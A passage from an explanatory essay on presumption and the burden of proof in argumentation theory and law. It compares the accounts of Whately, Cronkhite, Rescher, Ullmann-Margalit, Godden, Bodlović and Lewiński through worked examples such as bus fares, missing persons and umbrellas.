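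That is a good reason for caution in an inquiry that can continue, but a weaker one for a city council, which keeps charging fares while it investigates. Zarefsky's rule also makes the presumption depend on how the resolution is worded. A judge would presume false both a resolution that the city should keep its fares and a resolution that it should abolish them, although the city has to do one or the other. So the presumption can only require whoever affirms a resolution to defend it, and is not a reason to think the resolution false. The people who write the resolution decide which team has that burden.

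### Natural and artificial presumption

In *The Anatomy of a Dispute*, a chapter of their 1963 textbook *Decision by Debate*, Douglas Ehninger and Wayne Brockriede distinguish natural from artificial presumption. They imagine Mr. N standing at a bus stop on a hot afternoon, in the only patch of shade, when Mr. A arrives and says the spot is rightfully his. Mr. N has a natural presumption because he is already there. Existing institutions, customs and beliefs have the same kind of presumption. An artificial presumption is one people assign by agreement so that a debate can proceed, as the law does when it presumes a defendant innocent.

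Mr. A has to show both that Mr. N should leave the shade and that he himself should have it. This burden of proof stays with him throughout. The burden of going forward moves between them, and falls on whoever would lose if the bus arrived and ended the argument at that moment. Mr. N wins if the bus comes before Mr. A has given any reasons, but Mr. A wins if it comes just after he has made a prima facie case.

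Ehninger and Brockriede insist that neither kind of presumption is a judgment about who should have the ground. If so, it is not clear why Mr. A owes anyone an argument. They define his burden as the risk he takes in making the claim, but a risk is different from an obligation, as Kauffeld's teacher showed. They also say there can be no debate unless someone already occupies the ground, but two people who reach an empty patch of shade at the same moment can argue about it.

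The two kinds of presumption can favor opposite sides. In 1985 a college debate association chose the resolution that the United States was justified in giving military support to non-democratic governments. Rutledge reports that affirmative teams generally claimed the presumption on the grounds that the United States was already doing so, though a judge using Zarefsky's rule would have denied it to them.

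Rutledge wants natural presumption to prevail in parliamentary debate, where each round has a new resolution that often does not call for any change. Judges usually expected the affirmative, known as the government, to attack the status quo anyway, though no written rule required it. Defenders of a fixed presumption for the other team, the opposition, say that it makes up for the government's right to speak first and last. Rutledge found no statistical evidence that the order of speeches gives the government an advantage.

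If anything, the results favored the opposition. Rutledge says that governments had lost about 60 percent of rounds at most major tournaments of the National Parliamentary Debate Association for several years, but does not give the records behind the figure. We also cannot attribute the difference to presumption, because the government had only 15 minutes to prepare a case, and attacking a hasty plan is easier than building one.

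Grodd, in *Negative Debating*, had the opposite impression of high school policy debate. He coached in Georgia, where he thought negatives were losing more and more often and teams in elimination rounds almost always chose the affirmative when they could. He blamed judges for abandoning presumption, but he also blamed six other factors, including a rule that gave the affirmative a longer rebuttal. This is one coach's observation. Measuring the effect of presumption would require comparing similar rounds in which judges placed it differently.

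### A presumption for whatever someone attacks

In 1966 Gary Cronkhite proposed a rule for assigning presumption and the burden of proof without relying on the status quo. As Godden and Walton explain it, whoever starts a dispute has the burden of proof, and the position they attack has the presumption. The presumption is only the right to say nothing until the attacker has made a prima facie case. Cronkhite's rule also does not depend on what the audience believes, although he thought Whately had located presumption in the minds of an audience.

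Placing the burden of proof on whoever opens the dispute would have helped in the case of purgatory. A reformer who opens by denying that purgatory exists has to argue for that claim, as does a priest who opens by affirming it. They can assign the burden without establishing what Christians believed in the first century. In a debate round, the order of speeches shows who began. Elsewhere, people may disagree about who started the dispute, and each has a reason to wait for the other to speak first.

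Godden and Walton object that Cronkhite makes the concept of presumption redundant. Whately could cite a presumption to explain why the critic of bus fares has to argue, because the fares already exist and change needs a reason. For Cronkhite, saying that the fares have the presumption only means that their critic has to argue first.

Under Cronkhite's rule, Whately's grocer has to make his case because he attacked the Sunday ban. He answered the presumption against change with a presumption against restrictions, but pointing out that the ban is a restriction does not shift the burden to the council unless that alone makes a prima facie case. A debate judge who only wants to know how to decide a tie may not mind losing this second presumption, but the loss matters more to someone in the grocer's position.

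## Rescher's presumption in favor of the more plausible claim

Cronkhite's rule determines who has to argue first, but most disputes continue after that. In *Dialectics* (1977), the American philosopher Nicholas Rescher kept the initial burden of proof on whoever opens the dispute, but added a presumption that can favor either side as the dispute goes on, depending on whose claim is more plausible. A presumption is then a reason why someone has to argue, not just another way of saying that they do.

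Rescher wrote about knowledge in general. He thought that inquiry was more like a public argument under shared rules of evidence than like the work of Descartes's solitary thinker, who doubts whatever he can. He took his model from the formal disputations of medieval universities.

### A formal disputation

A proponent defends a thesis, an opponent challenges it, and a neutral judge decides who has won. The proponent may assert flatly that something is so, but the opponent may only assert cautiously that something is so for all the proponent has shown. Either may also make a "provisoed" assertion that one thing ordinarily holds provided that another does.

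Suppose the proponent claims that the town library is open today. The opponent replies that, for all she has shown, it may be closed. She answers that the library is ordinarily open on Mondays and that today is Monday. He replies that it is ordinarily closed on Mondays that are public holidays, and that for all she has shown, today may be one. She now has to show that today is not a holiday, perhaps by pointing out that the banks are open.

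The opponent never has to prove that the library is closed, or even that today is a holiday. The proponent has to support each of her flat assertions that he challenges, and in the end the judge considers the plausibility of the claims she has left without further support.

Walton (1992), in *Rules for Plausible Reasoning*, objects to one of Rescher's simplifying assumptions, that nobody ever makes a mistaken provisoed assertion. Under this assumption, the opponent cannot reply that this library is ordinarily closed on Mondays, as many libraries are. In real arguments, however, people often disagree about what ordinarily happens. Walton proposes giving the generalization its own plausibility and treating it as one more premise.

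### The burden of opening and the burden of replying

Godden and Walton explain that Rescher distinguishes two burdens of proof. The initiating burden stays with the side that opened with a thesis. The burden of reply falls on whichever side currently faces weighty evidence against its position, so this burden can pass back and forth.

When the proponent points out that today is Monday, she makes a prima facie case, and the opponent has to reply or lose. If he produces a calendar that marks today as a holiday, she has to reply. If she notices that it is last year's calendar, the burden of reply is his again. Throughout, she is still the one who has to show that the library is open.

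Godden and Walton think these burdens roughly parallel the two in law. The initiating burden does resemble the burden of persuasion. But the burden of reply is not the burden of production, although Rescher calls it "evidential", a name lawyers also use for the burden of production. Suppose a driver accused of carelessness calls one witness, who saw the accident from far away. That may meet the burden of production, even if the plaintiff's evidence is much stronger. The driver has still not met Rescher's burden of reply, because he would lose if the argument stopped there. In this respect the burden of reply is closer to the tactical burden.

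Van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2001), in *Strategic Maneuvering with the Burden of Proof*, would not call the burden of reply a burden of proof. They say a prima facie case shifts only the initiative. Their difference with Rescher is partly verbal, since he also holds that the initiating burden does not shift.

### What makes a claim plausible

An opponent who could challenge everything would never have to stop. He could ask the proponent how she knows today is Monday, and then how she knows her phone shows the right day. A presumption allows her to refuse to answer. Rescher holds that we should accept that things are as they ordinarily are unless we have a specific sign to the contrary, and the opponent has no such sign about her phone.

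When several claims compete, the presumption favors the most plausible one until someone shows that another is more plausible. Rescher mostly judges a claim's plausibility by the reliability of its source. Bodlović (2020), in *On the Differences Between Practical and Cognitive Presumptions*, lists the usual sources as the senses, memory, common knowledge and the word of other people, including experts. When these do not settle which claim is more plausible, Rescher turns to principles and prefers the simpler or more normal claim.

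Rescher also asks how easily a claim can "make its peace within the overall framework of our cognitive commitments", that is, how well it fits what we already accept. He calls the usual course of things the "cognitive status quo". Whately protected existing institutions and prevailing opinions because they were already there. Rescher protects the accepted picture of the world too, but he can prefer some accepted beliefs to others because they have better sources.

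For Rescher, weak evidence to the contrary does not defeat a presumption of this kind, because a counterargument has to make a rival claim more plausible. Prakken and Sartor, in *More on Presumptions and Burdens of Proof*, report that some legal writers think any counterargument nullifies a presumption, while others think this makes presumptions too weak. Bodlović, in *What determines the strength of practical and cognitive presumptions?*, argues that a very plausible claim does not necessarily need very strong evidence against it to be defeated.

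If two rival claims are equally plausible, neither has the presumption. Bodlović borrows an example of two palaeontologists who disagree about the fate of the Neanderthals when the evidence could support either. Each may reasonably keep developing his own theory, but neither can require the other to accept it in the meantime.

Rescher's presumption gives no default when the evidence is balanced, which is when people most need one. In a disputation, the initiating burden supplies one. The judge in Brian Schaffer's case found the evidence in equipoise, so plausibility would have favored neither side, but under the initiating burden the parents would have lost because they had opened the dispute. The palaeontologists have no such rule unless one of them counts as having started the argument.

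### The weakest link

Rescher distinguishes plausibility from probability. A.S.C., who reviewed *Dialectics* together with Rescher's *Plausible Reasoning* (1976), explains that plausibility ranks a claim by the standing of the sources or principles behind it, while probability weighs it against the alternatives. Suppose two careful biographies give different years for a composer's birth. Both dates are highly plausible because each comes from a good source, but they cannot both have a probability above one half.

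The difference affects how we combine claims. Rescher's central rule concerns valid arguments whose premises are consistent with each other. The conclusion is at least as plausible as the least plausible premise:

If A₁, ..., Aₙ entail B, then plaus(B) ≥ min(plaus(A₁), ..., plaus(Aₙ)).

Suppose we want to know when Clara reached the island, and we rate the plausibility of three claims: the ferry left at noon, according to the harbor log (0.9); the crossing took two hours, as a passenger remembers it (0.6); and Clara was on board, according to a rumor (0.4). Together these claims imply that she arrived at two o'clock, so that conclusion has a plausibility of at least 0.4, the lowest of the three ratings. If the ratings were independent probabilities, the chance that all three claims were true would be 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.216.

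The rule also makes "A and B" exactly as plausible as the less plausible of the two claims. The combined claim entails both A and B, so it cannot be more plausible than either. A and B together entail the combined claim, so it must be at least as plausible as the less plausible one. By the same reasoning, the three claims about Clara taken together have a plausibility of exactly 0.4.

In probability theory, the same figure of 0.4 is the upper limit on the probability that all three claims are true. The probability reaches that limit only if the other two claims are certain to be true whenever the rumor is. Rescher therefore gives the combined claim the highest value that any assignment of probabilities could. Four claims with a plausibility of 0.8 each still have a plausibility of 0.8 together, whereas a debate team's chances fall with every independent issue it has to win.

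Welch, in *Coping with Ethical Uncertainty*, classes Rescher's theory as numeric, but the weakest-link rule uses the numbers only to rank claims. We could replace them with "log", "memory" and "rumor" and still conclude that Clara's arrival at two is as plausible as a rumor. To multiply the numbers, we would need to know how much more plausible a log is than a rumor, which usually nobody knows.

Walton defends the rule by considering what a sensible opponent would do. Such an opponent would attack the rumor, because the argument fails without it and he has no reason to find the conclusion more plausible than that premise. The proponent therefore needs someone who saw Clara on board, since better evidence about the ferry's departure would not help her.

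Walton also gives counterexamples. Suppose we have good evidence that Jones is less than five feet tall, and other good evidence that Jones is an All-Star forward for the Los Angeles Lakers. By the rule, it should also be plausible that Jones is both, but it is not. Rescher does require the claims to be compatible with each other and with certain "fundamental" facts, but Walton complains that Rescher does not say which facts these are. The requirement also does not help with two coin tosses, because heads on the first toss is compatible with heads on the second, yet heads on both is less likely than heads on the first.

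In the case of coins, Rescher could fairly reply that he is not measuring likelihood and that no source supports heads over tails. An almanac with 1,000 entries is harder to explain. If excellent sources give each entry a plausibility of 0.99, the claim that every entry is correct also has a plausibility of 0.99. The presumption would then favor a perfect almanac, and anyone who suspected a mistake would have to find it. But if each entry independently had a 99 percent chance of being correct, the chance that all were correct would be about 1 in 23,000.

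The rule also needs a supplement when several separate arguments support the same conclusion. Suppose Virgil, who is very reliable, reports a fire at the university, and so does Vanessa, who is less reliable. Adding her report should not make the fire less plausible than it was on his report alone. Walton therefore takes the plausibility of the weakest premise in each argument and gives the conclusion the highest of these values. If one argument has premises at 0.9 and 0.2 and another has premises at 0.6 and 0.8, their values are 0.2 and 0.6, so the conclusion gets 0.6.

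This still doesn't raise a claim's plausibility when a second witness confirms the first. Walton discusses a rule from a 1986 guide to expert systems, which are computer programs that imitate a specialist's reasoning. The rule adds the two values and subtracts their product, so 0.6 and 0.2 give 0.68. That seems right if Vanessa saw the fire herself, but not if she heard about it from Virgil.

### Repairing an inconsistent set

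Good sources sometimes contradict each other, and Rescher's advice is to give up the least plausible claim. Rational Responders' *Plausibility Theory & Paradox Resolution* works through a case with three claims, which we can imagine as reports about missing office keys:

- Tom or Lucy has the keys (0.7).
- Tom does not have them (0.4).
- Lucy does not have them (0.5).

These three claims cannot all be true, so we drop the least plausible, that Tom does not have the keys. The other two entail that he does, and by the weakest-link rule this conclusion has a plausibility of at least 0.5. If the numbers were probabilities, we would not have to drop any of the claims, since each can have a fair chance of being true even though they cannot all be true together.

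We can use the repair to decide what to believe for now, but Rescher also wants to use it to decide who has the burden of proof. Tom now has to show that he does not have the keys, because someone slightly more reliable vouched for Lucy. He may feel that this is a weak reason to put the burden on him. It would be enough for deciding whose desk to search first, but we would want a better reason before accusing him of anything.

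### Why presume anything at all?

In *Presumption and the Practices of Tentative Cognition* (2006), Rescher argues against suspending all judgment until we have proof. A presumption is only a candidate for truth, but if we never trusted our senses or other people's word, we would avoid some false beliefs and have almost no true ones. Rescher compares making a presumption to choosing the course of action that risks the least harm, and calls such a presumption the "epistemic analogue" of the presumption of innocence.

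Bodlović tests the comparison with two cases. In the first, Anne is about to leave home, and the forecast gives a 50 percent chance of rain. She should presume that it will rain and take an umbrella, because getting soaked is worse than carrying an umbrella for nothing. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit had this kind of case in mind when she treated presumptions as rules for proceeding under doubt. In the second, Andy looks out of the window and sees what appears to be his cat in a tree. His wife Jane, a radical skeptic, remarks that the senses can deceive. Rescher would have Andy presume that the cat is there, because Andy would otherwise have to suspend judgment about everything he sees.

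Anne has no idea whether it will rain, but Andy has very good evidence about his cat and lacks only absolute proof. They also face different losses. Anne gets wet only if she leaves the umbrella behind and it rains. If Andy stops trusting his eyes, he loses all the other beliefs that depend on them, even if he is wrong about the cat.

New information can also affect the two presumptions differently. Suppose Anne learns that the forecast was an April Fool's joke that gave a 50 percent chance of rain everywhere in the world. If she already thought rain and dry weather equally likely, she should still take the umbrella. But if Andy learns that his neighbor has an identical cat, he no longer has much reason to presume that the cat in the tree is his.

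Bodlović concludes that Rescher's comparison needs qualifying, and asks why Andy needs a policy about harmful errors when his evidence already makes the claim likely. Rescher can answer that the policy concerns trusting one's eyes in general. This is a reasonable answer to Jane, but most disputes are not with skeptics. If Andy's neighbor says that the cat in the tree is hers, both of them trust their eyes, and whoever loses the argument can go on doing so. The harm of doubting everything therefore doesn't help us decide which of them has the presumption, and we have to ask whose evidence is better.

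Rescher says his justification concerns method and does not promise that following a presumption will lead to the truth. Bodlović replies that a method can hardly serve inquiry if it usually produces errors. Rescher does allow experience to confirm or discredit a presumption. If people who trust a certain kind of source keep getting into trouble, they should trust it less. They have to use their senses and memory to notice the trouble, so the check is partly circular. It would not satisfy Jane, but it can still show that some sources are worse than others.

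Rescher's defense of simplicity is weaker. He prefers simpler theories because they are easier to teach, learn and use, and denies assuming that nature is simple. These may be good reasons to try the simpler theory first, but a scientist with a complicated theory could fairly ask why she should have the burden of proof because her rival's theory is easier to teach.

### Disagreement about what is normal

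Van Eemeren and Houtlosser object that in practice people often disagree about what the status quo is. Bodlović adds that people can agree about what it is and still disagree about whether it matters. Two people may both accept that patients usually trust their doctors, while one of them thinks patients ought to make up their own minds. She will not accept that she has the burden of proof just because most patients do otherwise.

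In the case of the midwife with the cheap treatment, Whately had no way to tell whether the physicians' eminence outweighed their bias, but Rescher can ask which source is more reliable about the treatment. If the midwife has kept careful records of 200 patients and the physicians have never tried the treatment, her claim may well be more plausible than theirs.

The physicians may reply that a midwife's records are not evidence. Rescher expects this difficulty, and thinks that a rational dispute requires an impartially fixed common ground about what counts as evidence. A court has rules and a judge to provide one, but the midwife and the physicians have no such authority, which is the lack Sidgwick complained about. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser let the parties choose their own common ground, but that helps only if they can agree on one.

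Even so, Rescher has made some progress, because people who disagree about how reliable a source is can often check its record. The physicians could compare the midwife's past reports with what later happened to her patients, and if they refuse, they at least owe her a reason. By contrast, people who disagree about which doctrine of purgatory came first may never find out, and even if they did, they could still ask why the older one deserves protection.

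### Plausible facts and disputed policies

Van Eemeren and Houtlosser also object that people argue about policies and morals as well as facts, and that an account like Rescher's covers only some of these arguments. Rescher might accept the point, since according to A.S.C. he limited his discussion to the factual domain.

Policy disputes do contain many factual claims, and Rescher's method suits two exchanges over such claims in the debate over free buses. The negative has to answer if the clinic's own records show that patients miss appointments because of the fare, and the affirmative has to answer in turn if the city's accounts show that fares pay for the evening service.

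It is less clear what would make "The city should make its buses free" plausible. Even if every fact in the dispute has an excellent source, the two sides may still disagree because one cares more about the patients and the other about the hospital cleaners who travel home at night. *Is Practical Reasoning Presumptive?* argues, against Walton's later use of presumption, that the issue in practical reasoning is a proposal, not a proposition, so it is misleading to speak of the burden of proof shifting back and forth.

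In the missing keys example, at least one of the three reports was false, so it made sense to drop the least plausible. But free buses could help the patients and also strand the cleaners. Since both claims can be true, neither has to be dropped, and the council still has to decide what to do. To decide which side should argue first, it can ask who proposed the change or which mistake would be worse, but it can't settle this by ranking the two claims by plausibility.

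## Presumptions as rules for proceeding under doubt

The council cannot wait for everyone to agree about the buses, because it keeps charging fares in the meantime. Edna Ullmann-Margalit's rules for proceeding under doubt suit people who, like the council, must act before they know enough. In her 1983 essay "On Presumption", she wrote such a rule as pres(P, Q), which Godden and Siegel (2011), in *Presumptions in argument*, read as "P raises the presumption that Q."

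In the case of the man missing for seven years, P is his long unexplained absence, which triggers the presumption, and Q is the claim that he is dead. Given P, a judge must proceed as if Q were true, unless or until she has sufficient reason to believe that he is alive. For example, she can order his insurer to pay his wife.

The judge does not have to believe that the man is dead. Ullmann-Margalit wrote that a presumption entitles people to treat a claim as true when deciding what to do, but "neither requires nor entitles" them to believe it. The judge may keep a hunch that he is living abroad under another name, but she still has to order the payment.

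A rule of this kind resembles an ordinary generalization with exceptions, such as that birds normally fly, which lets us conclude that Tweety the bird flies unless he turns out to be a penguin. Macagno and Walton (2012), in *Presumptions in Legal Argumentation*, think that a presumption also shifts the burden of proof to the other side, and that people use it when the evidence falls short of the required standard of proof. An insurer that doubts the man's death therefore has to give a reason or pay, while someone who doubts that Tweety flies can simply say so.

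The insurer can resist in four ways, according to a list Godden and Siegel take from Godden's earlier work with Walton. It can show that P is false because the man sent a postcard in the fourth year. It can argue that the rule is a bad one because seven years is too short. It can argue that the rule does not fit this case because the police wanted him for fraud and he had a reason to hide. Or it can produce evidence that he is alive. The insurer has to overcome the presumption only with the fourth reply. With the other three, it tries to stop the presumption from arising, and the wife has the burden of proof until the presumption arises.

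### Likelihood, cost and convenience

*Argumentation Theory Without Presumptions* (Lewiński, 2017) summarizes three kinds of reason Ullmann-Margalit gave for having a presumption. One is that the presumed fact, Q, is likely given the known fact, P. For example, most people who have been missing for seven years are dead, so a court that proceeds as if a missing person is dead will usually be right.

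Likelihood does not explain why American law sets the period at seven years, though. Polish law sets it at ten, but not because missing people survive longer in Poland. If the person disappeared in an air or sea disaster, Polish law shortens the period to six months. The shorter period makes sense because few people survive a plane crash without anyone finding out.

Another reason is that one mistake may be worse than the other. Courts presume defendants innocent because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Whately saw that this presumption does not rest on how likely defendants are to be innocent. Courts did not always presume innocence. Ullmann-Margalit mentions the old trials by ordeal and by battle, in which a man charged with a crime was punished unless he cleared himself.

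Crummey (2025), in *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics*, gives an everyday example. If a friend does not turn up for coffee, you should probably presume that she forgot, not that she stayed away to humiliate you. Forgetting is more likely, and wrongly treating her as cruel could end the friendship.

The remaining reason is procedural, because people need some way to proceed when the evidence can't settle a question. Suppose a husband of 50 and a wife of 45 die in the same plane crash, and nobody can tell who died first. Each has left everything to the other or, if the other died first, to a child from an earlier marriage. The English Law of Property Act presumes that the younger person survived, so the wife inherits and everything passes to her daughter. A California statute in force in the 1930s presumed that a man of this age survived a woman of this age, which would have given everything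 to his son. Polish law presumes that the couple died at the same moment, so each child inherits from his or her own parent.

The Polish rule may be the fairest, but no legislature chose its rule because it knew more about plane crashes than the others did. Convenience is a good reason for having some rule, but not for choosing one rule over another. A legislature can choose one anyway, and people can write their wills accordingly. In an ordinary argument nobody has the authority to choose a rule for everyone, so a presumption there needs support from likelihood or from the consequences of mistakes.

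### A threshold for proceeding

The cost of mistakes can justify proceeding on a claim that is probably false. As an illustration, let p be the probability that q is true. Wrongly proceeding on q costs a, wrongly refusing to proceed on it costs r, and a correct decision costs nothing. Proceeding is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)a. Refusing is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is pr. Proceeding is therefore cheaper when

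(1 − p)a < pr, which is the same as p > a/(a + r).

Suppose Anne rates the harm of carrying an umbrella for nothing at 1 and the harm of getting soaked at 9. The threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, so she should proceed as if it will rain whenever the chance of rain is above 10 percent. At 11 percent she should take the umbrella, even though she would be foolish to believe that it will rain.

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which matches the preponderance standard. If convicting an innocent defendant is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should treat the defendant as innocent unless the probability of guilt is above 0.9.

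*Presumptions in argumentation* (Bodlović 2022) gives an example in which Jim wants Anne to leave the umbrella at home and has to show that the chance of rain is below 40 percent. If he can only argue it down to 41 percent, they take the umbrella. On the simple model, a threshold of 40 percent means that getting soaked is one and a half times as bad as carrying an umbrella for nothing.

The calculation requires a probability, which people often lack. Bodlović points out that Anne may know only that the chance of rain is between 30 and 60 percent. That is enough for her to take the umbrella if her threshold is 10 percent, but it does not settle the matter if her threshold is 40 percent. A rule to take the umbrella when in doubt would settle it, which is an advantage of Ullmann-Margalit's rules over working out the best choice each time.

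The parties may also disagree about how bad each mistake would be. The missing man's wife may think it four times as bad to leave a widow without money as to pay out on a living man, while the insurer thinks the opposite. She would then treat him as dead if the probability of his death were above 0.2, and the insurer would do so only if it were above 0.8. If they both put the probability at 0.6, she will think the insurer should pay and the insurer will think it should not.

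Whately's town is a harder case for the calculation, because its police arrest only guilty people but the court still owes each of them the presumption of innocence. If the jurors knew this about the police, the probability of innocence would be almost zero, and they could convict before hearing a witness. Someone who justifies the presumption by the harm that mistakes do can still agree with Whately, because police who know that every arrest leads to a conviction have less reason to be careful. But this means counting the effects of having the rule as well as the harm done by a single wrong verdict.

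### How much evidence defeats a presumption?

Ullmann-Margalit's rebuttal clause leaves open how much evidence is enough to rebut a presumption, a question American lawyers have argued about for more than a century. Suppose the wife sues the insurer, which calls a witness who thinks he saw her husband at a railroad station two years ago. On the view associated with James Bradley Thayer, the presumption gave the insurer only a burden of production. The testimony meets that burden, and the presumption vanishes like a bursting bubble. The jurors may still treat the long silence as evidence of death, but if they find the evidence evenly balanced, the wife loses.

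Edmund Morgan, a later scholar of evidence, wanted presumptions to shift the burden of persuasion. The insurer would then have to convince the jurors that the man is alive, and the wife would win if the evidence were balanced. The Federal Rules of Evidence follow Thayer in civil cases, unless a federal statute or another rule provides otherwise.

Morgan's followers object that one doubtful witness should not be able to destroy a presumption that lawmakers had good reasons to create. The insurer could answer that it had nothing to do with the disappearance, and that it is hard to prove a man is alive if nobody can find him.

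Which view is better probably depends on why the presumption exists. If it rests on likelihood, the wife loses little when it vanishes, because seven years of silence still make death likely. If it rests on the harm a mistake would do, there is still a reason to favor her when the evidence is balanced, because leaving a widow without money is just as harmful after the witness testifies. A presumption that exists only for convenience can vanish as soon as there is evidence to decide on. For example, a court has less need for a rule based on who was younger if a rescuer saw the wife breathing after the plane crash.

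Godden and Walton adopted the bursting bubble theory for everyday argument. They thought that because a presumed claim has not been proved, defeating the presumption should take much less than proving the opposite. But this does not fit well with their view that a presumption's strength depends on its justification. If any contrary evidence were enough to defeat a presumption, the presumption of innocence would end with the prosecution's first witness.

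### Changing a belief or making a decision

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford doubt that most arguments need a burden of proof. They defend a Bayesian theory in which an argument's strength depends on how much it should change our degree of belief in its conclusion. Suppose the jurors begin with odds of 9 to 1 that the missing man is dead, a probability of 0.9. They think a reported sighting is three times as likely if he is alive as if he is dead. By Bayes's rule, they divide the odds by three, which leaves 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75.

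So testimony that ends the presumption of death on Thayer's view may still leave the jurors fairly confident that the man is dead. A probability of 0.75 meets a preponderance standard but not the insurer's threshold of 0.8.

Hahn and Oaksford note that a court has to reach a decision, while people in a discussion often want only to become more or less confident of something. If the man's old neighbors are wondering what became of him, the sighting lowers their confidence from 0.9 to 0.75, which may be all they want from it. They have no threshold to meet, so nobody loses by missing it. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* answers that everyday burdens of proof differ from legal ones in some ways but have a similar structure.

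Ullmann-Margalit could accept much of what Hahn and Oaksford say, since her rules apply only when somebody has to act. But many everyday arguments lead to action. If the neighbors are deciding whether to hold a memorial service, they need to know how confident they must be before going ahead.

Even then, the numbers do not show that anyone is obliged to argue. If the probability of death is 0.75 and the court requires 0.8, the wife has only a tactical burden to bring more evidence. To show that she or the insurer owes the other side reasons, we would need a rule about who must supply them.

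### What "presumably" adds to a claim

In *Presumption as a Modal Qualifier*, Godden (2017) builds on Ullmann-Margalit and treats "presumably" as a qualifier on a claim, like "possibly" or "probably". Godden argues that such words help us manage the risk of being wrong, because each marks a different kind of risk. Calling someone "probably" dead describes the strength of the evidence, while calling him "presumably" dead means that people may act as if he is dead by default, although nobody has established that he is.

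Godden (2022), in *On the Normativity of Presumptions*, sets out the inference as follows:

- If r, then presumably p, unless d.
- r.
- Therefore, presumably p.

In the example, r is the long unexplained absence, p is the man's death, and d is whatever would defeat the presumption. The qualifier "presumably" also carries over to what we infer from p. If he is presumably dead, then his wife is presumably a widow and their daughter presumably has one living parent. A relative who drops "presumably" may forget that all three claims are false if he comes home.

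Bermejo-Luque (2016), in *Being a Correct Presumption vs. Being Presumably the Case*, distinguishes presuming something from concluding that it is presumably so. A receptionist who tells a visitor "You'll be here for the interview" has presumed something but need not have drawn a conclusion. Godden and Walton grant that not every presumption begins as an inference, but reply that if the visitor objects, the receptionist has to explain what entitled her to presume it, and her explanation will be an inference.

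Godden agrees with Ullmann-Margalit that presuming is not a kind of believing, and would reserve "presumably" for claims we act on for practical reasons. He thinks "plausibly" is enough for claims we accept because of the evidence. Bodlović would use "presumably" for both, distinguishing practical presumptions, such as Anne's that it will rain, from cognitive ones, such as Andy's that his cat is in the tree. Bodlović thinks "plausibly" is too weak for Andy's claim because two contradictory claims can both be plausible, and a cognitive presumption has to be the most plausible claim. Godden could answer that "most plausibly" would be enough, so this part of their disagreement is mostly about words.

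Anne and Andy differ in more than their wording. Bodlović connects practical presumptions with the argument from ignorance. Anne proceeds as if it will rain because nobody has proved that it will not. But nobody has proved that it will rain either, so Jim could argue in the same way for leaving the umbrella at home. Their ignorance supports both arguments equally, and Anne's is better only because getting soaked is worse than carrying an umbrella.

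Practical presumptions also supply a default when the evidence is balanced, which Rescher's presumption in favor of the more plausible claim does not. If Anne and Jim have to leave and still cannot tell whether it will rain, Anne wins and they take the umbrella. Bodlović contrasts them with Diane, who holds that the Earth is round, and Steve, who holds that it is flat. If Diane's and Steve's arguments somehow turned out equally strong, Bodlović would call the debate a draw and have them suspend judgment. Anne and Jim's disagreement cannot end in a draw, because they must either take the umbrella or leave it behind.

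Engel (2021), in *Dr Livingstone, I Presume?*, rejects a choice between the two models and argues that presumption involves both a practical inference and an attitude toward the truth. The greeting in the title fits this view, since Henry Morton Stanley had good evidence of who the man in front of him was and also had to say something. Mixed cases like this are probably common. Separating the evidential reasons from the practical ones still helps, because new evidence could weaken Stanley's grounds for using the name without removing his need to speak.

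### Does an objector owe an argument?

When Steve denies that the Earth is round, he might owe Diane an argument, meaning reasons that could persuade her, or only an explanation of why he disagrees, whether or not it convinces her. In an earlier paper, *On Presumptions, Burdens of Proof, and Explanations*, Bodlović (2020) held that an explanation is enough to reject a cognitive presumption, but rejecting a practical one requires an argument.

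Suppose Steve explains that the government fabricated the evidence for a round Earth. Diane does not accept this explanation, but knowing it helps her, because Steve already rejects the scientific evidence and she could otherwise only guess what might change his mind. In Bodlović's example, she answers with her own conspiracy theory. She says the flat-Earth movement got its best press coverage on the day the government passed a controversial health law, so perhaps the government invented the movement as a distraction. This is a poor argument about the shape of the Earth, but it may make Steve less satisfied with his explanation.

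Jim's case is different because he and Anne are about to leave. If he explains that the tea leaves predict a dry day, he uses up time and gives her no reason to change her estimate of the rain. In 2020 Bodlović would have said Jim owed Anne an argument. By 2022 he allowed Jim to give an explanation and only strongly advised him to argue.

The later view seems better. If Jim offers nothing but tea leaves, they take the umbrella, and saying that he has also broken a rule adds little. But the later view also makes Jim's special burden look less like an obligation, because he has to give some reason for disagreeing, as Steve does, but needs an argument only if he wants to win.

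### Could theorists drop the idea?

Lewiński thinks that argumentation theory may not need presumptions. He divides them into three groups and finds that other concepts already cover each one. Framework presumptions, such as the presumption that people mean what they say, make conversation possible. Philosophers of language already cover these with the principle of charity, the idea that we can understand speakers only if we take them to be right about most things. Material presumptions are claims that people accept as starting points, for example because a reliable witness reported them. Aristotle called such claims *endoxa*, or reputable opinions, and modern theorists speak of common ground.

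Formal presumptions are general rules, which Lewiński rewrites using the philosopher John Searle's formula "X counts as Y in context C." In American common law, for example, a person who has been missing without explanation for seven years counts as dead. The legal scholar Ronald Allen had made a similar argument in 1981. He wrote that lawmakers handle cases in which a married couple die together by creating a rule of decision, which lawyers then label a "presumption." Allen concluded that there is no such thing as a presumption.

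Lewiński sees presumptions as by-products of these other things, so a theory of presumption always turns into a theory of something else. He leaves it to other theorists to find out what the idea adds, and says that they presumably have the burden of proof.

Bodlović replies that practical presumptions cannot be treated this way, because no other qualifier expresses a commitment to act on a claim without evidence that favors it. Searle's formula helps to show why, since a dollar bill that counts as money really is money, whereas the missing man who counts as dead may be alive. If he walks into the courtroom, the judge has to stop treating him as dead. To cover this, Lewiński would have to add to the formula that the man counts as dead only until someone gives sufficient reason to think otherwise, which would turn it back into Ullmann-Margalit's rule.

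Lewiński could answer that lawyers can write such a rule without the word "presumption". That is true, and dropping the word might help them, since Thayer and Morgan used it for rules with different effects. His argument is also fairly convincing for framework and material presumptions, because charity and common ground already allow for mistakes. It is weaker for rules about how to act under doubt. He relies on one himself, a presumption against extra concepts, when he appeals to Occam's razor (the principle that we should not keep more concepts than we need) and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to keep the concept of presumption.

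## The burdens taken on by proposing and accusing

Fred Kauffeld thinks that in ordinary argument, people usually take on a burden of proof through something they do in speaking, such as making a proposal or an accusation, and that the other side does not need a presumption in its favor. He would probably ask what the defenders of presumption have done to take on the burden of proof that Lewiński gives them.

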